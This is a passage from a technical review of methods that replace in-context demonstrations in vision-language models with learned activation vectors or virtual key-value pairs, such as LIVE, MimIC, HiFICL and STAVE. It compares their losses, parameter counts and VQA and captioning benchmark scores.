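The shift for B has the same direction as the shift for A but is three times as large. The shift for C has a different direction, because C starts from a different output. No single vector can produce all three shifts. The example also holds $d$ fixed, whereas in a real head $d$ varies because $q$ determines which demonstration tokens get the most attention.

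The algebra is exact for one head in one layer. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) points out that in a full model, the query's activations can already reflect the demonstrations by a later layer. There, $u'$ is no longer what the head would output without demonstrations. A trained vector therefore has to reproduce changes that build up from layer to layer, and only experiments can show how well it does this.

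### One vector per layer

Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *LIVE*, made the strongest simplification. LIVE adds the same shift for every query, and it adds it to the output of whole layers instead of single heads:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha_\ell v_\ell$$

Training adjusts one vector $v_\ell$ and one weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer. In Idefics-9B, the older vision-language model that Peng and colleagues used, this comes to 131,104 parameters.

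They trained LIVE on 8,000 question-answer pairs. For each one, the model ran twice, once with 32 randomly chosen demonstrations and once with only the query and the vectors. The loss was

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{demonstrations}} \,\|\, P_{\text{vectors}}\right) + \lambda L_{\text{label}}$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both runs give the same probabilities for the answer. The second is the ordinary loss for predicting the correct answer. Every query comes with different demonstrations, so the vectors can't simply encode the details of one set.

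LIVE scored 58.5% on VQAv2 and 50.1% on OK-VQA, compared with 56.2% and 48.5% for the model with 32 demonstrations in its prompt. Exact imitation would only match the prompted model, so LIVE's extra points come from the label loss. When Peng and colleagues removed that loss, LIVE scored 54.8% and 46.9%, slightly below the prompted model. With the label loss alone, it scored only 41.6% and 44.0%, so imitation accounts for most of LIVE's gain.

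The number of demonstrations in the imitated prompt mattered little. LIVE reached 56.8% on VQAv2 when trained with one demonstration per query, which is better than prompting with 32 demonstrations. This accuracy can't have come from the imitated prompts, because prompting with one demonstration gives only 51.4%.

Decoding the vectors suggests what they contain. The top tokens for LIVE include "Question", "Short", "?" and "answer", which look like pieces of a prompt template. Hendel and colleagues' task vector decodes mostly to "yes" and "no" on the same data. It made the model answer "yes" or "no" to questions that called for something else in 111 cases, compared with three for LIVE.

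Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *M²IV*, kept the fixed shift but used two vectors per layer, one for the output of the attention heads and one for the output of the feed-forward network. This doubles the number of parameters, to about 262,000 in a model like Idefics2. They also added a third loss, which encourages matching entries of the two outputs to vary together and different entries to vary independently. Averaged over OpenFlamingo, Idefics2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the scores were:

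| Accuracy (%) | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 43.1 | 31.0 | 20.8 |
| 16 demonstrations | 60.1 | 51.4 | 39.9 |
| Task vector (Hendel and colleagues) | 47.9 | 38.2 | 23.9 |
| LIVE | 62.2 | 53.5 | 39.2 |
| M²IV | 63.9 | 55.4 | 43.4 |

M²IV used about a quarter as much training data as LIVE. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers, it scored 76.9, compared with 74.1 for LoRA and 67.2 for 16 demonstrations. Li and colleagues also trained versions on contexts of 128 and 256 demonstrations, which the model processed in overlapping windows. The 256-demonstration version gained another 2 to 3 points on the three datasets in the table.

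Removing the label loss lowered M²IV's accuracy by an average of 2.2 points over seven benchmarks. Removing the matching loss lowered it by 9.1 points, and removing the third loss by 13.0. The last figure likely overstates the third loss's contribution. Without that loss, M²IV has the same two kinds of loss as LIVE and twice as many vectors, yet it scored 53.1% on VQAv2, 9 points below LIVE. The other settings probably suited the full method but not the reduced one.

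### One vector per head, with a size that depends on the query

MimIC, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, stays closer to the algebra. Each head gets its own vector $v$ and a small linear function $f(q)$ that estimates $\log Z_D$, the only part of μ that depends on the demonstrations. The head's output becomes

$$u' + \tilde\mu\,v, \qquad \tilde\mu = \frac{e^{f(q)}}{e^{f(q)} + Z_Q}$$

In the example above, $v = (-2, 4)$ gives the right output for both A and B if $f$ estimates $Z_D$ correctly. For C, it gives (−0.5, 3) instead of the correct (0, 2.5), because the direction of the shift is fixed.

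The loss has two parts. One is the squared distance between the activations with and without demonstrations, averaged over layers, and the other is half the label loss. MimIC has 0.26 million parameters in Idefics-9B, and Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples. The caption scores below are CIDEr, which measures overlap with captions written by people:

| Idefics-9B | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO captions |
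|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 29.3 | 30.5 | 63.1 |
| 32 random demonstrations | 56.2 | 48.5 | 105.9 |
| Demonstrations with similar images | 58.1 | 51.1 | 110.6 |
| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | 30.2 | 31.0 | 74.0 |
| Task vector (Hendel and colleagues) | 43.7 | 32.7 | 84.7 |
| LoRA, 1,000 examples | 55.6 | 47.1 | 97.8 |
| LIVE, 1,000 examples | 53.7 | 46.1 | 112.8 |
| LIVE, 8,000 examples | 58.5 | 50.1 | – |
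| MimIC, 1,000 examples | 59.6 | 52.1 | 114.9 |

The row for 8,000 examples comes from Peng and colleagues. Both papers report identical scores for the model with and without random demonstrations, so their tests appear to match. MimIC beats LIVE with an eighth of the data. But its lead over prompting with demonstrations shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.6 on VQAv2 and from 3.6 to 0.9 on OK-VQA when the demonstrations contain images similar to the query image.

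The table also shows that an earlier comparison understated how well LoRA can perform. Peng and colleagues reported 49.0% on VQAv2 and 34.2% on OK-VQA for LoRA trained on 8,000 examples, but they adapted only the last layer's output. LoRA on every attention layer did much better with 1,000 examples.

MimIC lost 1.7 points on VQAv2, 1.1 on OK-VQA and 2.4 on captions when Jiang and colleagues gave each head a fixed size instead of a query-dependent one. The fixed-size version still beat LIVE by more than 4 points on both VQAv2 and OK-VQA with the same amount of data, so most of MimIC's advantage on those two datasets must come from its other changes, such as placing vectors in heads and matching activations layer by layer.

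MimIC also matches the activations of the prompted model more closely than LIVE does. At the first answer token on VQAv2, the average distance to the activations of a run with 32 demonstrations is 43.0 for the unmodified model, 33.8 for LIVE and 30.2 for MimIC. So MimIC removes only 30% of the distance, even though it is more accurate than the run it imitates. Part of the remaining distance may be unavoidable, since two runs with different demonstrations wouldn't match exactly either.

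### Virtual demonstrations

*HiFICL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each head eight learned key-value pairs instead of approximating the shift. The head attends to these pairs as it would to the tokens of a demonstration, so both the size and direction of the shift can depend on the query. In the example, one such pair with the value (0, 4) and a suitable key would give the right output for all three queries.

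Li and colleagues trained HiFICL on 1,000 examples using only the label loss, without having it imitate a run with demonstrations in the prompt. MimIC took 7.5 times as long to train on VQAv2 because each of its training steps includes such a run.

HiFICL writes the eight keys of a head as a product of two matrices, and does the same for the values. The paper describes this as a low-rank restriction that prevents overfitting. But its usual setting allows a rank of 8, which restricts nothing, because a matrix of eight keys with 128 numbers each can't have a rank above 8. The two factors contain more numbers than the matrix they replace (1,088 against 1,024), which gives HiFICL its 2.2 million parameters. The factors did help, since removing them from the keys or the values lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.8 points, but probably by making training easier rather than by preventing overfitting.

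On Idefics2, HiFICL scored 72.1% on VQAv2 and 59.6% on OK-VQA, compared with 69.3% and 58.7% for MimIC, 69.1% and 55.1% for LoRA, and 66.2% and 57.7% for prompting with eight demonstrations. Turning off the rescaling of the original output, so that the learned pairs only add to it, lowered HiFICL's scores by 1.9 points on VQAv2 and 1.1 on OK-VQA. This agrees with Xiong and colleagues' finding that a vector needs the rescaling as well as the addition. Training HiFICL to match a prompted run, as MimIC does, also lowered its scores, by 2.0 points on VQAv2 and 0.4 on OK-VQA.

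LIVE did much worse without a prompted run to imitate, while HiFICL did slightly better, probably because the two differ in capacity. LIVE has few parameters and a rigid form, so it may train better on a full set of answer probabilities, which carry more information than labels alone. HiFICL has 17 times as many parameters and can fit the labels directly, so imitating the prompted model's mistakes would only make it worse.

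Li and colleagues call HiFICL a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It closely resembles prefix tuning, a 2021 method that also adds learned keys and values to every layer of a frozen model.

### Two vectors before the first layer

STAVE, the method that Ding and colleagues published in October 2026, changes nothing inside the layers. It adds two vectors to the embeddings, the activations that enter the first layer. The readout vector goes to the last token of the prompt and the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". The context vector goes to most of the other tokens, including those of the question and the picture. If $N$ tokens share a vector $w$, each one receives

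$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + \frac{w}{\sqrt{N}}$$

so the total size of the change doesn't grow with the number of tokens. The two vectors have 8,192 parameters in a model with 4,096 numbers per token, and a change this early can affect every layer.

Two vectors are necessary because tokens differ so much in their influence. Ding and colleagues measured this in Idefics2 on questions about flowers, before any training. A single vector shared by all the tokens would put 61% of its squared size on image tokens, which account for almost none of the gradient, and less than 2% on the readout tokens, which account for 76%. The best directions for the two groups were also nearly at right angles, so one vector couldn't work well for both.

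STAVE trains on labels alone, but each of its 1,000 examples appears in two prompts, one with demonstrations and one without. The training loss is the sum of the label losses on the two prompts.

### The methods under one protocol

Scores for the same method vary so much between papers that comparing them is risky. LoRA's score on VQAv2 with Idefics2 and 1,000 examples is 66.5% in the MimIC paper, 69.1% in the HiFICL paper and 71.1% in the STAVE paper. MimIC's caption score on Idefics2 is 132.9 in its own paper, higher than the 129.5 that HiFICL's developers report for HiFICL, although they put MimIC at 128.3. Ding and colleagues reran all the methods except M²IV with the same data, prompts and scoring:

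| | Parameters in Idefics2 | Idefics2: VQAv2 | OK-VQA | Captions | LLaVA-Interleave: VQAv2 | OK-VQA | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | – | 47.6 | 29.5 | 80.5 | 27.7 | 12.9 | 107.3 |
| Eight demonstrations | – | 67.4 | 57.4 | 119.3 | 68.6 | 48.4 | 118.9 |
| 16 demonstrations | – | 67.6 | 56.2 | 129.5 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 124.5 |
| LoRA | 17.6 million | 71.1 | 59.2 | 132.8 | 74.7 | 53.1 | 129.4 |
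| Prompt tuning | 82,000 | 72.8 | 59.2 | 131.0 | 74.7 | 54.2 | 129.7 |
| LIVE | 131,000 | 69.7 | 58.2 | 128.2 | 75.2 | 53.7 | 129.8 |
| MimIC | 263,000 | 71.3 | 59.7 | 132.4 | 75.2 | 55.7 | 128.1 |
| HiFICL | 2.2 million | 71.6 | 60.3 | 128.7 | 75.4 | 54.5 | 130.2 |
| STAVE | 8,192 | 73.4 | 61.0 | 134.2 | 76.1 | 55.8 | 130.5 |

Every trained method scores higher than eight demonstrations in the prompt on every test. STAVE has the highest score in every column with the fewest parameters, but some of its leads are tiny, such as 0.1 points over MimIC on OK-VQA in LLaVA-Interleave. The score for each trained method comes from its best training epoch, which was chosen using the same questions as the final score. This favors the trained methods a little over demonstrations in the prompt, which have no training epochs.

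Prompt tuning puts 20 learned tokens at the start of the prompt and trains them on labels, without any model of what demonstrations do. It beats LIVE, MimIC and HiFICL on VQAv2 in Idefics2 and stays close to them elsewhere. LoRA does nearly as well. At this amount of data, following the algebra of attention more closely evidently doesn't make a method more accurate.

Trained methods did not always help. LIVE, MimIC, HiFICL and prompt tuning all scored below the 57.5% that Qwen-VL reached on OK-VQA with no demonstrations, and only STAVE improved on it, with 62.4%. STAVE also had a higher average score over five datasets than either STV or the averaged head outputs of Huang and colleagues.

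All the methods take about as long to run as a query with no demonstrations. In Idefics2, the first answer token took 98 milliseconds with STAVE, 108 with HiFICL and 1,430 with eight demonstrations in the prompt.

### Trained vectors as evidence

The model computes an extracted vector from demonstrations. If patching that vector into another run makes the model perform the task, the demonstrations produced an activation that encodes the task, because nobody fitted the vector to have this effect. Choosing heads with labeled examples, as Huang and colleagues did, weakens this argument somewhat.

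Even if injecting a vector makes a model perform a task, this doesn't show that the model ordinarily performs the task this way. With trained vectors, there is also no guarantee that demonstrations would ever produce a similar vector, because gradient descent chooses the values. The trained relation vectors described earlier have the same weakness.

Vectors trained to match the prompted model have a target that comes from demonstrations, but their accuracy is a poor measure of how closely they match it. Ding and colleagues tested MimIC on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy on OK-VQA falls from 54.5% with no demonstrations to 43.0% with four. MimIC learned from runs with four demonstrations and scored 64.6%. A faithful imitation would have scored about 43%, so most of what MimIC learned here must have come from the labels.

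A more direct measure is whether the vector changes activations in the same direction as demonstrations do. Peng and colleagues compared the two changes at the first answer token for 200 VQAv2 queries. The average cosine similarity was 0.74 for LIVE and 0.49 for Hendel and colleagues' extracted vector. LIVE is trained to produce outputs similar to those of the prompted run, so its high value is unsurprising. The extracted vector's similarity is arguably more interesting, because it was not trained to match the prompted run.

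Vectors trained only on labels have an even weaker link to in-context learning. HiFICL's virtual keys and values have the same form as those of real demonstrations, but its training uses no demonstrations. The method functions as light fine-tuning, so its success provides about as much evidence about in-context learning as LoRA's does.

Vectors trained to imitate demonstrations can fail when a real demonstration is added to the prompt. If they encoded the captioning task in the way demonstrations do, one more example should do little harm. In LLaVA-Interleave, however, a single demonstration cut MimIC's caption score from 134.6 to 3.3 and HiFICL's from 138.0 to 3.4. STAVE fell only from 138.8 to 133.9, but it was trained on prompts that included demonstrations. A version trained without them dropped from 135.2 to 11.3. The collapse therefore comes from training on one prompt format. It doesn't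 happen in every model, since MimIC mostly kept its score in Idefics2, but these vectors can depend heavily on the exact prompt used in training. In MAE-VQGAN, by contrast, adding a demonstration to Hojel and colleagues' extracted vectors changed the results only slightly.

Ding and colleagues also found that, before training and without demonstrations, LLaVA-Interleave begins its reply to almost every VQAv2 question with a token from the prompt template. Idefics2 often ranks the right answer first among the possible answers but almost never writes it. The readout vector alone makes the model answer, while the context vector alone improves the ranking but rarely changes the output. Much of the gain over the model without demonstrations therefore comes from getting it to answer at all. Demonstrations in the prompt probably provide much of the same help, which would explain why so many different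 interventions can replace them on these datasets.

Despite these doubts, trained methods can test which form of intervention can reproduce the effect of demonstrations, which extraction alone can't do. If the best possible fixed vector falls short and one with a query-dependent size does better, the effect must depend on the query, as the algebra predicts. MimIC's scores drop when the size is fixed and HiFICL's drop without rescaling, and both results suggest this dependence.

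A more flexible form can also fit the labels better, so higher accuracy doesn't show whether it imitates the effect of demonstrations more closely. One comparison by Jiang and colleagues largely does. They trained a version of MimIC to match the prompted model's output probabilities, as LIVE does, and measured each method's distance from the run with 32 demonstrations. On OK-VQA, the distance was 29.8 for this version and 34.1 for LIVE, and on VQAv2 it was 32.1 and 33.8. With the same kind of matching loss, query-dependent shifts in separate heads came closer to the effect of the demonstrations. MimIC has twice as many parameters, but this comparison is better evidence about in-context learning than any of the accuracy scores.

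A method can be accurate without closely imitating demonstrations. STAVE, the most accurate method in Ding and colleagues' comparison, uses vectors that can change the balance between the picture and the question. Demonstrations can't do this directly, because within a layer they reduce the attention on all of the query's own tokens by the same factor, $1-\mu$. HiFICL's virtual pairs have the same limit. Ding and colleagues count STAVE's ability to change this balance as an advantage, and they may be right.

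On simple text tasks, fitting the values adds little. Ding and colleagues tested five language models on Hendel and colleagues' 18 tasks. Prompting with 15 demonstrations averaged 90.8%, and STAVE averaged 91.5%. SITE, which takes its values from demonstrations and learns only how strongly to use each head, averaged 91.0%. Hendel and colleagues' single vector reached 75.8%. For these tasks, the activations computed from demonstrations already contain nearly all the information needed, and the main problem is where to insert them. To get a comparable result for questions about images, researchers would have to train methods like LIVE and MimIC only to match the prompted model, then check whether they also copy its mistakes.
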